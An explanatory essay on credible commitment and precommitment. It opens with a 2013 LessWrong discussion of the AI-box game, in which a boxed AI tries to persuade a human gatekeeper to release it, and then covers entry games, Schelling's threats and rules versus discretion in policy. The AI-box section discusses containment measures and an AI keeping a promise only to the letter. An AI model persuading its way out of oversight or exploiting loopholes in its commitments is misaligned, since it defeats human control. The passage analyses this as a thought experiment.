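# Does a commitment have value only if it might be broken? Credible commitment in one-shot decisions

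## What is a precommitment, and why would anyone say it must sometimes be broken?

A precommitment is a step that someone takes in advance to make it more likely that they will act in a certain way later. The usual example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths, but he knows that the song will make him want to steer towards them. So he has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and leave him there until they have passed the island. When the singing starts, he changes his mind but cannot act on it. Economists, game theorists and philosophers are interested in such steps because it seems odd that a person can end up better off by giving up options.

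In January 2013, a participant in *AI box*, a discussion thread on the internet forum LessWrong, claimed that a vow they had made in a game, to destroy an imaginary artificial intelligence, was useful only if they expected to break it at least occasionally. This is surprising because the best precommitment would seem to be one that holds. Whether the claim is true depends heavily on what its words mean, and several of them have both a loose everyday meaning and a stricter one.

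### Commitments, vows, threats and promises

A commitment is a step that makes a later action more likely by removing the alternatives or attaching a penalty to them. Ulysses' ropes remove the alternative. A savings account with a stiff fee for early withdrawal only penalizes it, since the saver can still take her money out early if she pays the fee. A precommitment is a commitment made before the situation that calls for the action. If Ulysses had waited until he could hear the Sirens, he would no longer have given the order to tie him up.

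A vow is a declared resolution backed only by the speaker's will, honour or reputation. Someone who makes a New Year's resolution to go to the gym three times a week can still stay on the sofa in February. They will have a bad conscience and perhaps face some teasing, but nothing prevents them from doing it. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *how can humans make precommitments*, asked how anyone could keep their future self from reasoning their way out of a resolution like this. The reply listed honour, pride, duty and guilt as emotions and attitudes that people can use to enforce one.

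These are real deterrents, so the line between a vow and a commitment is not sharp. The more people who have heard a resolution, the more embarrassing it is to drop, and a vow made before a large enough audience may hold a person about as well as the saver's withdrawal fee. But unlike being tied to a mast, a vow always leaves the other option open.

Some writers reserve "precommitment" for arrangements that close off the alternatives, while others apply it to any resolution about one's own future conduct. The players in *AI box* used the word in the looser sense, where "vow" would be more exact. They said they had "precommitted" to destroy the AI when, within the fiction of the game, they had only told their friends that they would.

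A promise or a threat can be a bare vow or something more binding. In a promise, the speaker undertakes to do something the other party wants, as when a borrower promises to repay a loan. In a threat, the speaker undertakes to do something the other party does not want, usually on a condition, as when a parent tells two quarrelling children that the family will go home instead of to the beach if they go on. In either case, the speaker may not want to follow through when the time comes. The borrower would rather keep the money, and the parent was looking forward to the beach. A participant in *how can humans make precommitments* suggested that evolution had given people a partial remedy, a desire to follow through even when doing so is not immediately rational, such as a lust for revenge strong enough to make people retaliate in a nuclear war.

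A commitment is credible when others expect the committed party to keep it. One of the players in *AI box* offered a narrower test, which they called the game-theoretic sense of the word, under which a commitment is credible if the party making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose a builder has left a £5,000 deposit with a customer and could earn an extra £3,000 by leaving for another job. Leaving would cost the builder £2,000 on balance, so the commitment passes the test. The customer, who holds the deposit, has good reason to believe the work will go ahead, but a neighbour who has never heard of the deposit lacks that reason, although the builder's incentives are the same. Having an incentive to keep a commitment is therefore different from being believed, though the first often causes the second. Another player pointed out that the wording of a commitment can also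 be a problem, since an AI that promised not to kill someone could kill everyone that person loved and still keep its commitment to the letter.

A one-shot decision is one that won't be repeated, so no future dealings reward keeping one's word. A traveller makes one when deciding whether to tip at a roadside restaurant in a country they will never visit again, whereas a regular customer has to consider the next visit. Most everyday vows are supported by the prospect of a next visit, or by friends who will still be there next week. Without that support, keeping a vow depends almost entirely on the speaker's own will and honour.

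Using an exception to a vow is different from breaking it. Someone who vows to give up alcohol "except at weddings" and then drinks at a wedding has kept the vow, because they stated the exception beforehand. Someone who vows to give up alcohol without stating any exception breaks the vow by drinking at a wedding, even if they privately meant to allow it all along.

### The game of January 2013

The vow in the thread belongs to a thought experiment. Researchers have built an AI that may be far more intelligent than any human, and they cannot be sure of its aims. They keep it in a "box", meaning that it can affect the world only by sending text to a person, the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper can leave it there, release it or destroy it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, had turned this situation into a two-player role-playing game, the AI-box experiment. One player takes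 the part of the AI and has up to two hours to persuade the other, in a typed conversation, to let it out. According to a participant in the thread, the game was aimed at people who believed that a box would be enough protection.

Yudkowsky then proposed a harder version, which a user called ancientcampus quoted to open the thread on 22 January 2013. The gatekeeper can end the game at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends that he or she will do so as soon as the game begins. The AI player may prepare one sentence and send it the instant the game starts, so the gatekeeper will see at least that sentence before being able to type anything. Other users posted opening sentences for the AI, and several people replied as the gatekeeper, very often with "AI DESTROYED".

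These rules don't bind the gatekeeper. The announcement to friends makes hesitation a little embarrassing but doesn't prevent it. Some participants thought of stronger measures, including two that would be precommitments in the strict sense. One participant would have let gatekeepers believe they could release the AI without giving them the means to do so, which removes the most dangerous option. Another proposed that the gatekeeper take a sedative before the session, in a dose large enough to prevent any later memory of what the AI had written.

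The exchange began over whether a gatekeeper might as well wait a while before destroying the AI. A user named ygert objected that the gatekeeper had said up front that the destruction would be immediate. Nothing forced the gatekeeper to abide by this, ygert acknowledged, but the announcement was a "Schelling fence". The term, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, means a conspicuous line that a person resolves not to cross because they fear there will be no obvious place to stop beyond it. ygert wrote that a gatekeeper would not want to make a policy of crossing such fences.

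The player who had taken the gatekeeper's part disagreed. This was apparently the user handoflixue, whom another commenter names when seconding the gatekeeper's answer to the very next proposal. In a brief response to ygert, the player described the precommitment as "only being useful IFF I expect to violate it at least occasionally", where IFF is the logician's abbreviation of "if and only if". A longer comment gave the reasons. With one unstated step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

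1. The people who arranged the test put a human in charge of destroying the AI. They could have used an automatic switch that destroyed it after a single message.
2. Their choice makes sense only if they wanted it to be possible that the human would not destroy the AI.
3. A gatekeeper who was certain to destroy every AI, whatever it wrote, would do exactly what the switch would have done. (This is the unstated step.)
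4. So the vow has value only if it works as a sieve, through which most AIs fail to pass and a few succeed.
5. The vow is therefore useful only if the gatekeeper expects to violate it at least occasionally.

The player described using a "sieve", destroying AIs whose opening message was not enticing enough and continuing to talk with any that did better. The player also had a personal motive. They had come to the game knowing that it might provide a fun conversation, and a gatekeeper who always typed the two words at once would never have one. Some AIs did get through the sieve, and at one point in the thread a gatekeeper player counted two that they had not killed.

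Taken literally, "if and only if" means both that a vow is useless if its maker never expects to break it, and that any vow its maker expects to break occasionally is useful. Nothing in the argument supports the second claim. A gatekeeper could break the vow at random, or for the worst of the AIs, and gain nothing. The player's reasons concern only the first claim, which is the interesting one.

Breaking the vow doesn't necessarily mean releasing the AI, because the vow was to destroy it *immediately*. A gatekeeper who reads a second sentence has already broken the vow, though the AI is still in its box. One gatekeeper player felt obliged to read the first message and give it at least some chance of stopping them from destroying the AI at once, but they were content to keep the chance of release at zero, so for them a successful message would only lead to a longer conversation.

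Participants in the thread made different assumptions about why a human was in charge. One assumed there was some "off-screen" reason why anyone had to talk to the AI, since otherwise a rock would always win as gatekeeper. Another supposed that people had built the AI to solve problems and needed somebody to ask it questions. The difference matters to the argument because people might need a human to read the AI's answers without wanting that human to waver over the destruction.

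### Four things that "expect to violate" could mean

The player never spelled out what expecting to violate the vow consisted in. At least four readings are possible:

- (a) Without the vow, the gatekeeper would sometimes have spared the AI.
- (b) Even with the vow in force, and against their own intention, the gatekeeper may lapse.
- (c) The gatekeeper plans to make exceptions for certain AIs.
- (d) Other people, or the AI, are unsure that the gatekeeper will keep the vow.

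These four claims are true under different conditions, but they are easy to confuse because a single gatekeeper might fit all of them.

Whether the gatekeeper would have deviated without the vow is a counterfactual question. Ulysses is a clear example, because he sailed past the Sirens but would have steered for them without the ropes. A commitment can thus satisfy reading (a) and never be broken. Calling this "expecting to violate" the commitment stretches the phrase, because no violation occurs and nobody predicts one. The phrase does capture a thought the player may have had, that a vow makes no difference if the person would have behaved the same way without it.

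A lapse is a failure to keep a vow that is still in force. Someone may sincerely intend to go to the gym three times a week while knowing from earlier years that they have a one in three chance of keeping it up until summer. Anyone liable to lapse despite a vow would normally have been at least as liable to skip the gym without it, so when reading (b) holds, reading (a) usually does too. Ulysses shows that reading (a) can hold without reading (b).

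Planned exceptions involve no weakness of will. A runner might vow to run every morning but plan to stay in when the pavements are icy. She is nearly certain that she will miss some days, and on those days she will be doing what she intended. But unless she told her friends about the exception for ice, she will be breaking the vow as they understood it.

The talk of a sieve fits this reading best. The gatekeeper told friends flatly that the AI would die at once, and so resembles the runner who left out the ice. One gatekeeper player's account of how they decided suggests why it would have been hard to announce the exception too. They began with a low estimate, "call it 1%", that a given AI was friendly, meaning that its aims were good for humanity. If the opening message left the estimate at 1% or below, they would certainly destroy the AI. If the estimate rose to 1.1%, they might well destroy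 it anyway, because they did not know exactly where their threshold lay. A gatekeeper in that position can tell friends that there are exceptions but cannot say precisely what they are. If the gatekeeper then spares an AI, an onlooker will struggle to tell whether the sieve has worked or the gatekeeper's resolve has failed.

Other people's doubt about a vow is separate from the gatekeeper's own resolve. A gatekeeper may be fully resolved while the friends who heard the vow put the chance of its being kept at one half. Everyone can also believe a gatekeeper who has already decided to listen. This reading is the furthest from the player's sentence, which is about what "I" expect. It still belongs on the list because threats and promises influence people through what they believe, and a boxed AI that was sure to die whatever it wrote could not improve its chances by writing something useful.

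Watching the game would not show which reading was correct. If the gatekeeper types "AI DESTROYED" within a second, they have kept the vow. But they may also have needed the vow to do it, run a one-in-ten risk of losing their nerve, had an exception in mind that did not apply to this AI, and surprised all their friends.

The word "occasionally" suggests a series of cases in which the gatekeeper destroys most AIs and spares some. The player talked that way too, hoping that "the next one" would offer a better hook, and in the thread there always was a next one. But the game Yudkowsky described has only one AI, one opening sentence and one decision.

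## Can a commitment be valuable if it is never broken?

The player in the LessWrong thread claimed that a vow is useful only if its maker expects to break it at least occasionally. A single commitment that helps its maker and is certain to be kept would refute this as a general rule. The standard example in economics is a firm trying to keep a competitor out of its market.

### The entry game

Suppose a town has one supermarket, the incumbent, and a rival chain is deciding whether to open a store there. If the rival stays out, the incumbent earns 10 and the rival earns 0. If the rival enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by leaving prices alone, and each firm earns 5. Or the incumbent can fight by slashing prices, and then it earns 2 and the rival loses 2. Both firms know these figures, and they play this game only once.

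To make the rival expect a price war, the incumbent might announce that it will fight anyone who opens a store. Game theorists would use backward induction to check whether this announcement works. They start with the last decision in the game, work out what the party making it would choose, and use the answer to predict the decision before it. Here the last decision is the incumbent's, after the rival has opened its store. The incumbent gets 5 from accommodating and 2 from fighting, so it accommodates. The rival can predict this, so it expects 5 from entering and 0 from staying out, and it enters despite the announcement.

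Now suppose that before the rival decides, the incumbent signs a contract it cannot escape, which obliges it to slash its prices if a competitor opens. The rival would lose 2 by opening and earn 0 by staying out, so it stays out and the incumbent earns 10. The incumbent gains 5 by giving up the option of accommodating. It never breaks the contract, and it never has to cut its prices because no competing store opens.

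Even without the contract, the rival can stay out in equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the incumbent plans to fight, the rival does best to stay out, and if the rival stays out, the incumbent never has to carry out the plan. But this equilibrium rests on a threat that the incumbent would drop as soon as the rival entered. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, points out that such equilibria are not "subgame perfect", which means that they include plans that a player would not follow if the time came. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this stricter requirement, and Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the interest that Selten and other theorists took in such problems to Thomas Schelling, who had shown how much depends on whether people can commit themselves. The contract leads to the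 same outcome as the empty threat, but it gives the rival a good reason to stay out.

### How sure does the rival have to be?

The rival doesn't need to be certain that the incumbent will fight. Suppose it puts the chance at *p*. If it enters, it expects to earn

−2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 7*p*,

which is less than zero when *p* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. A rival that puts the chance of a price war at 75% expects to lose 0.25 by entering and stays out. At 70% it expects to gain 0.1 and enters.

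Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gave a general version of this threshold. He scaled the payoffs so that the threatened party gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying the threat without being punished, and −X by defying it and being punished. The threat works if the chance of punishment is greater than 1/(1 + X). In the entry game, a gain of 5 counts as 1 and a loss of 2 counts as 0.4, so the threshold is 1/1.4, which is 5/7 again. A heavier punishment can deter at a lower probability. If a price war would cost the rival 20 instead of 2, the rival would stay out whenever the chance of a price war was above 20%.

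A commitment can therefore be somewhat unreliable and still work. The rival would stay out even if it believed the incumbent had a one in four chance of escaping the contract. But the incumbent gains nothing from that chance, since it earns 10 whether the rival is 75% or 100% sure of a fight. If the doubt grows beyond 2/7, the rival enters and the benefit disappears. Extra certainty does no harm in this game, and it provides a margin in case the rival is more sceptical than expected. Schelling (1956) made the general point in *An Essay on Bargaining*: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

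This assumes that the rival understands the situation. A real competitor might not hear about the contract, or might care more about having a store in the town than the incumbent realised. If it enters anyway, the incumbent has to fight and earns 2, when it could have earned 5. Schelling saw such mishaps as a reason to prefer moderate threats, including threats that carry only a chance of punishment. But the contract can still be worth signing. If the chance of the rival entering anyway is *q*, the incumbent expects 10 − 8*q* with the contract and 5 without it, so it gains from signing as long as *q* is below 5/8.

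### The value of a commitment

The value of a commitment is the payoff its maker gets with it minus the equilibrium payoff they would get without it. In the entry game, the maker gets 10 with the contract and 5 in the backward-induction equilibrium without it, so the contract is worth 10 − 5 = 5.

A commitment has no value when its maker would have chosen the committed action anyway and everyone knows it. Suppose the incumbent has a warehouse full of food about to expire, so that a price war would earn it 6 instead of 2. It would then fight an entrant without any contract, because 6 is more than the 5 it would earn by not fighting. The rival would foresee this and stay out, and the incumbent would earn 10 whether it signed or not. Schelling suggested calling such an announcement a "warning" rather than a threat. A landowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a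 warning, because she would want to call them if he stayed. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat, and he may wonder whether she would do it. A warning can still be useful if the other party learns something new from it, such as the state of the food in the warehouse, but then the benefit comes from the information.

The player's claim is right about this on reading (a), where "expecting to violate" a vow means that one would have acted differently without it. The contract has value only if the incumbent would be tempted to accommodate an entrant. But the incumbent could be tempted to accommodate without doing so. Unlike Ulysses, the incumbent doesn't even experience the temptation, since it would arise only after the rival had entered, and the contract keeps the rival out.

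A commitment can also have a negative value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can confess or deny. With the payoffs Rasmusen uses, both get 5 if both deny and 0 if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect gets 10 and the other gets −5. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and get 0. A suspect who bound himself to deny would get −5 instead, because his partner would still confess. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that no simple one-sided commitment leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Commitments can lead to cooperation if each party commits to cooperate on condition that the other makes the same commitment. If both suspects make such commitments and keep them, each gets 5. If either suspect could break his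 commitment, the other would have no reason to rely on it.

### Tested, carried out and broken

It is easy to run together three things that can happen to a threat. The other party tests it by doing what the threat was supposed to prevent. The threatener then either carries it out or breaks it. In the entry game, the possibilities are:

| What happens | The threat to fight | Incumbent earns | Rival earns |
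|---|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | Untested | 10 | 0 |
| The rival enters and the incumbent fights | Tested and carried out | 2 | −2 |
| The rival enters and the incumbent accommodates | Tested and broken | 5 | 5 |

The rival will enter if it can see in advance that the incumbent would break its threat. Before the rival decides, then, the incumbent is choosing between a threat it can't break, which brings 10, and a threat it will break, which brings 5. It would earn 2 only if the rival mistakenly entered despite a threat the incumbent can't break. A way out may seem sensible because, once the rival has entered, the incumbent would earn 5 by breaking its threat instead of 2 by fighting. Schelling observed that after a threat has failed, it can no longer deter, and both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment.

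A successful threat never has to be carried out, so its record can be hard to interpret. Suppose a school threatens to expel any pupil who sets off the fire alarm as a joke, and it has expelled nobody in ten years. Perhaps the threat has worked perfectly and no pupil has dared to touch the alarm. But the list of expulsions would also be empty if several pupils had set off the alarm and the head teacher had broken the threat every time by not expelling them.

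Unlike a threat, a promise has to be carried out when it works. If someone offers £100 for the return of a lost dog and a neighbour brings it back, the owner has to pay. Schelling therefore concluded that it is wasteful to promise too much, but often not to threaten too much. If the neighbour would have looked for the dog for £100, an offer of £500 wastes £400. A threat that is more severe than necessary wastes nothing if the other party believes it and complies. It is a problem only if its severity makes people doubt it, or if there is a serious risk of having to carry it out.

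The temptation to break a promise also tends to be real, whereas the temptation to break a successful threat stays hypothetical. In one of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once he is free he will have every reason to talk, and both men know it. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. The prisoner might then be tempted for years to inform on the kidnapper and never do it. The commitment would still have been very valuable to him, because it got him released.

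Schelling made the same point about the legal "right" of corporations to be sued. No company wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money, because lenders could not enforce its promise to repay. A company therefore benefits from being open to lawsuits even if it always pays on time and is never sued.

### How people bind themselves

The contract in the entry game was binding by assumption. Real people and firms have to find a way to bind themselves, and much of Schelling's essay is about how they do it. He began from a paradox, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

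The most drastic method is to make retreat impossible. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot withdraw, and an enemy who sees the fire knows that the army will have to fight. In one of Schelling's cases, a driver approaching another car speeds up until he can no longer stop in time. If the other driver realises this, she has to give way, because only she can still prevent a crash. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who had the last opportunity to avoid an accident. This type of commitment leaves that opportunity to the other side, and it works only if they notice. If the other driver is looking at her phone, speeding up just makes a crash more likely.

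A person can also delegate the decision to someone who will want to carry out the threat or has no authority to do otherwise. A house buyer can send an agent who has been told to pay no more than a certain price, and then make himself impossible to reach. An insurance company's threat to sue a motorist is more convincing than a private citizen's, because the company has other claims to settle and wants a reputation for carrying out its threats. The incumbent supermarket could put a local manager in charge of prices and pay her a bonus for every competitor that closes. If a rival opened, she would start a price war even though the owners would prefer her not to.

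A person can also commit by arranging to pay a forfeit. Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would refuse. The bet has made his claim true, so he doesn't need to bluff. The seller does best to accept $16,000 if that is better for the seller than no sale.

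In the entry game, accommodating an entrant pays the incumbent 3 more than fighting, so a forfeit works only if it is greater than 3. Suppose the incumbent will forfeit 4 if it accommodates. Accommodating would then leave it with 1 and fighting would leave it with 2, so it would fight. The rival stays out, and the incumbent earns 10 and never pays the forfeit. If the forfeit is only 2, accommodating would leave the incumbent with 3, which is still better than fighting. The rival sees this and enters, and the incumbent accommodates and pays the forfeit. Schelling described an inadequate penalty as simply a loss that the player would impose on himself. The incumbent would fully expect to break this commitment, and the commitment's value is −2 because the incumbent ends with 3 instead of the 5 it would have earned without it.

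A forfeit is also open to renegotiation. The seller of the house could find the person who took the buyer's bet and offer them a small payment to call it off, since that person will collect nothing if the buyer keeps to his limit. Schelling suggested that the buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that it would be too expensive to negotiate with them all. He thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the methods available were ambiguous or worked only occasionally.

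### Moving first

The threats so far have been conditional, since the incumbent fights only if the rival enters. A commitment can also fix what someone will do regardless of how others respond. Economists usually study this with the Stackelberg model, in which one firm, the leader, publicly commits to a level of output and another firm, the follower, then chooses its output. They compare it with the Cournot model, in which the two firms choose at the same time.

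*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) works through an example with two identical firms. The price is 4 minus the total quantity the firms produce, and producing a quantity *q* costs a firm 3*q* − 0.4*q*². If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 5/11 and earns a profit of about 0.12. If one of them can commit to an output first, it produces 1. The follower then can't make a profit, so it produces nothing, and the leader earns 0.40. The commitment is therefore worth about 0.28 to the leader.

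The leader is tempted here as well. Once the follower has decided to produce nothing, the leader could raise its profit from 0.400 to about 0.417 by cutting its own output to 5/6. But if the follower expected that cut, it would produce a little, about 0.14, and the leader would then want to cut its output further. The follower would expect this too, and the reasoning continues until both firms are back at 5/11. The leader therefore gains 0.28 because it cannot cut its output to earn an extra 0.017. Its commitment is never broken, but unlike a successful threat, it is carried out, since the leader does produce 1.

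Bizzotto and colleagues mainly study leaders who can commit only partly, for example to producing an amount within some range. In their model, a partial commitment never gives the leader more than committing to the best single quantity would, and it can leave the leader worse off than if the firms had chosen at the same time. In one case, the leader can either commit to producing more than 1/8 but no more than 1/3, or leave itself free to produce any quantity outside that range. In one equilibrium, it commits to the range and produces 1/3, for a profit of about 0.08. It believes that if it took the other option, the follower would expect it to produce only 1/8 and would respond by producing a lot. The model has no uncertainty about demand or costs, though, so the leader has no need to stay flexible in case circumstances change.

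### The chain-store paradox

One objection is that firms do fight entrants without any contract, to build a reputation. Selten examined this idea with a story about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of 20 towns, one after another. Fighting the first few competitors would seem a natural way to keep the rest away.

With the payoffs of the entry game, fighting early entrants is worthwhile if it deters enough later ones. If the chain accommodates an entrant in every town, it earns 20 × 5 = 100. If it fights the first entrant and that scares off the other 19, it earns 2 + 190 = 192. Even if it had to fight 12 entrants before the remaining eight gave up, it would earn 24 + 80 = 104. But Rasmusen explains that, by backward induction, the chain will accommodate every entrant. In the last town, it has no future competitors to impress, so it accommodates, whatever it did before.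 In the nineteenth town, it has nothing to gain by looking fierce, since everyone knows that it will accommodate in the twentieth, so it accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every competitor therefore enters, and the chain earns 100. If it could have bound itself from the start to fight in every town, it would have earned 200 without fighting anyone.

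Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, was troubled by this result, which he saw as a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He thought that explaining how people really behave would require a theory of limited rationality. The economist Robert Rosenthal instead proposed that each player should assign a probability to every later choice in the game and reason backwards from those probabilities. On this view, a competitor that has watched the chain fight three times might put the chance of a fourth fight above 5/7 and stay out, although strict backward induction implies that the chain would not fight.

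The argument also depends on a known last town. Rasmusen shows that it fails if the game might always continue, for instance with a constant chance of another round, as long as that chance is high enough and the players care enough about the future. He thinks the most successful change is to suppose that the players have incomplete information, for example about one another's payoffs. The chain might then be one that enjoys price wars, and even a chain that doesn't may want to be mistaken for one that does.

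None of these remedies makes reputation work in a one-shot decision. If the chain fights in the first town, it does so because of what it hopes to gain in the other 19, and someone making a one-shot decision is in the same position as the chain in the last town. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) notes that reputation mechanisms need accurate monitoring and patient players. But even a patient player who is accurately monitored gains nothing from a reputation they will never use again.

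Schelling suggested that people can sometimes create future dealings by dividing one large decision into a series of small ones. If two people agree to give a million dollars each to the Red Cross, either might cheat after the other has paid. If they take turns to give small amounts, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither risks more than one instalment. This works only for decisions that can be divided, and a supermarket chain can't open a store in small instalments. When the decision is made only once and can't be divided, the incumbent needs something that works without future dealings, such as a forfeit, a manager with the wrong incentives or a contract it can't escape. If it can only give its word, and the rival has no other reason to believe that it will fight, it goes back to earning 5.

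## When is a vow better with exceptions than without them?

The supermarket in the entry game knew every payoff before it signed its contract, and it learned nothing afterwards that might have changed its plans. Most people know less when they make a vow. The runner who vows to run every morning can't tell which mornings will be icy. On an icy morning, she has a reason to stay in that she didn't have when she made the vow.

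Two readings of the LessWrong player's claim apply to the runner. On reading (c), she plans exceptions, and on reading (b), she may lapse against her own intention. She will miss some runs either way, and her friends may not notice any difference. Whether missing a run does her any good depends largely on when she misses it. Planned exceptions fall on icy mornings, but lapses may fall on any morning.

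### What a guard can learn at the door

Suppose a manager tells the night guard of a locked building to admit nobody. Of every 100 people who ring the bell, two have a real emergency and 98 are impostors. Admitting someone with an emergency is worth 100, admitting an impostor −50, and turning anyone away 0.

If the guard has to treat all callers alike, the manager's rule is right, because admitting nobody earns 0 per caller and admitting everybody earns 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 50 = −47. But a guard who could recognise every emergency would admit only the 2 callers in 100 who have one and earn an average of 2 per caller, so the value of perfect information is 2 per caller.

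In general, a fixed rule earns the best average payoff of any single action, while perfect discretion earns the average of the best payoffs in each case. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff from action *a* in circumstances *s*, and E means the average over all circumstances, then

max E[*u*(*a*, *s*)] ≤ E[max *u*(*a*, *s*)],

where "max" means choosing the best action. Perfect discretion can't do worse than the rule, because someone who is free to choose each time can always choose what the rule would have required.

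But real guards make mistakes. Suppose this one recognises 90% of emergencies but also admits a fraction *f* of the impostors. Making exceptions then gains 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 = 1.8 per caller and loses 0.98 × 50 × *f* = 49*f*, so exceptions are worthwhile only if *f* is below 1.8/49, or about 3.7%. The net gain is 1.31 per caller if *f* is 1%, but at 4% the guard loses 0.16 per caller and would do better never to open the door, even while turning away 96% of impostors. The limit is this low because impostors outnumber emergencies by 49 to one.

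The guard can admit a caller without being sure, because the benefit is twice the possible loss and admitting someone is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above one in three. Listening may also take time. If that counts as a loss of 1 per caller, exceptions are worthwhile only when *f* is below about 1.6%. These figures assume that impostors don't learn which stories work, and one who did could raise *f*.

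Suppose the guard intends to admit nobody but loses their nerve with one caller in 20, whoever it is. Each lapse loses 47 on average, so the guard loses 2.35 per caller. The guard who makes exceptions and wrongly admits 1% of impostors opens the door to about one caller in 36 but gains 1.31 per caller. Both guards expect to violate the manager's order occasionally, but only the second benefits, because that guard opens the door mainly when there is a good reason to.

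A lapse could still turn out well if what weakens the guard's resolve is a sign of a real emergency, such as bleeding. For such lapses to be worthwhile overall, the guard must be more than 24.5 times as likely to give way to a caller with an emergency as to an impostor. A guard whose nerve fails at random doesn't meet this condition, because he is equally likely to give way to either.

The manager could also change the order to "admit nobody except in an emergency". The guard could then admit the same people and earn the same 1.8 − 49*f* without breaking the order. The benefit comes from treating different callers differently, not from breaking an order. A flat order has an advantage over one with exceptions only if stating the exceptions would do harm or nobody can put them into words. The LessWrong gatekeeper who didn't know their own threshold had the second problem.

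### Why governments tie their own hands

Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can do worse by choosing the best action in every situation than by following a fixed rule, even if it is well informed and wants only what is best for society, because other people anticipate its choices. Their argument changed how economists think about government policy.

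In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. But if people do build there, its best response is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. People can predict this, so they build, and the government pays. If the government had been unable to build flood defences, nobody would have moved there. It is in much the same position as the supermarket that would rather accommodate a rival than fight one.

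Kydland and Prescott apply the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected:

*u* = *u*\* + λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*),

where *u* is unemployment, *u*\* is its natural rate, *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expected and λ is a positive number. Suppose the natural rate is 5% and λ is 0.5. If people expect no inflation and the government creates 2%, unemployment falls to 4%. But people who know that the government is tempted to do this will expect 2%, and unemployment will stay at 5%. The government may then be tempted to create still more inflation. This stops only when inflation is so unpopular that another surprise is no longer worth it. The country ends up with high inflation and the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices.

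This doesn't contradict the result about the guard, which took the mixture of callers as given. On the flood plain, people build houses because the government is free to protect them, whereas a runner's plan to stay in when it is icy doesn't make ice more common. Kydland and Prescott describe this as the difference between a game against people who form expectations and a "game against nature".

Kydland and Prescott's argument favours rules, but the rules can have exceptions. They note that a plan can make each decision depend on things people can observe. A government might refuse to protect any new houses on the flood plain but promise to protect those built before it announced the rule. Nobody can qualify for this exception by building now, so it doesn't encourage anyone to build. In their patent example, once someone has invented something, a government would do best to let everybody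 copy it, but if people expected that, few would bother to invent. A patent that lasts for a fixed number of years rewards inventors and still lets others use the invention later. The government keeps its word if it lets the patent expire on schedule, but cancelling it early would break that word and give other inventors reason to worry.

### Making exceptions expensive

Sometimes the exceptions can't be listed in advance. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, considers a government that tells its central bank to keep inflation at 2%. Nobody would want the bank to stick to this target through every recession, bank run, natural disaster and war. But if the government tells the bank to deviate whenever circumstances justify it, an approaching election might come to count as a justification.

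One remedy is to allow exceptions but attach a penalty to them. Suppose that overriding the target is worth 3 to the government before an election and 20 in a banking crisis. If the penalty is 2, the government will override the target in both cases. If it is 30, the government won't do so even in a crisis. With any penalty between 3 and 20, it will override the target only in the crisis. A penalty of 10, for example, leaves it with a net gain of 10 when it does so. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) make a related point about governments that promise to manage their currency's value by a rule. The stronger the commitment, the more a government loses by deviating from it, and they consider this a key reason why policymakers hold back from strong commitments.

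Lohmann argues that the penalty a government faces for breaking its word often comes from an audience. She compares two couples. In the first, a man asks a woman over dinner in a restaurant how she would feel about marrying him. The second couple say yes in a church full of relatives. The first couple could later disagree about whether anyone had promised anything, while the church ceremony leaves much less room for doubt.

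Audiences differ in whether they accept a good reason for breaking a promise. Lohmann describes the French government's promise to fix the franc's value against the German mark. When Germany reunified, German interest rates no longer suited France, and France might have had good reason to break the promise. But she thinks French voters probably wouldn't have followed the explanation and would have punished the government anyway. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Each time, it explained why to a small group of bankers, economists and wage negotiators, and according to Lohmann its reputation didn't suffer.

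The Bundesbank is the best case so far for the LessWrong player. Its target was useful, though the bank often missed it and could expect to miss it again. Unless the bank had stated the conditions for missing in advance, the misses were violations, not exceptions, and Lohmann calls such cases excused "defections". But the bank's audience had the expertise to tell a good reason from a bad one and would be watching again the following year. Lohmann's account is also a theory illustrated with cases, so it doesn't rule out other explanations for the bank's good reputation.

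In her 1992 model, an escape clause changes the central bank's policy in extreme cases even though the government never uses it. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to dismiss or override the banker at a cost. With the figures above, the banker can ignore the government before an election, because overriding would gain the government 3 and cost it 10. In a crisis, overriding would gain it 20. The banker can prevent an override by departing from the usual policy far enough to give the government 10 of that 20. Overriding would then gain it only the other 10, which is no more than the cost, so the government leaves the banker alone.

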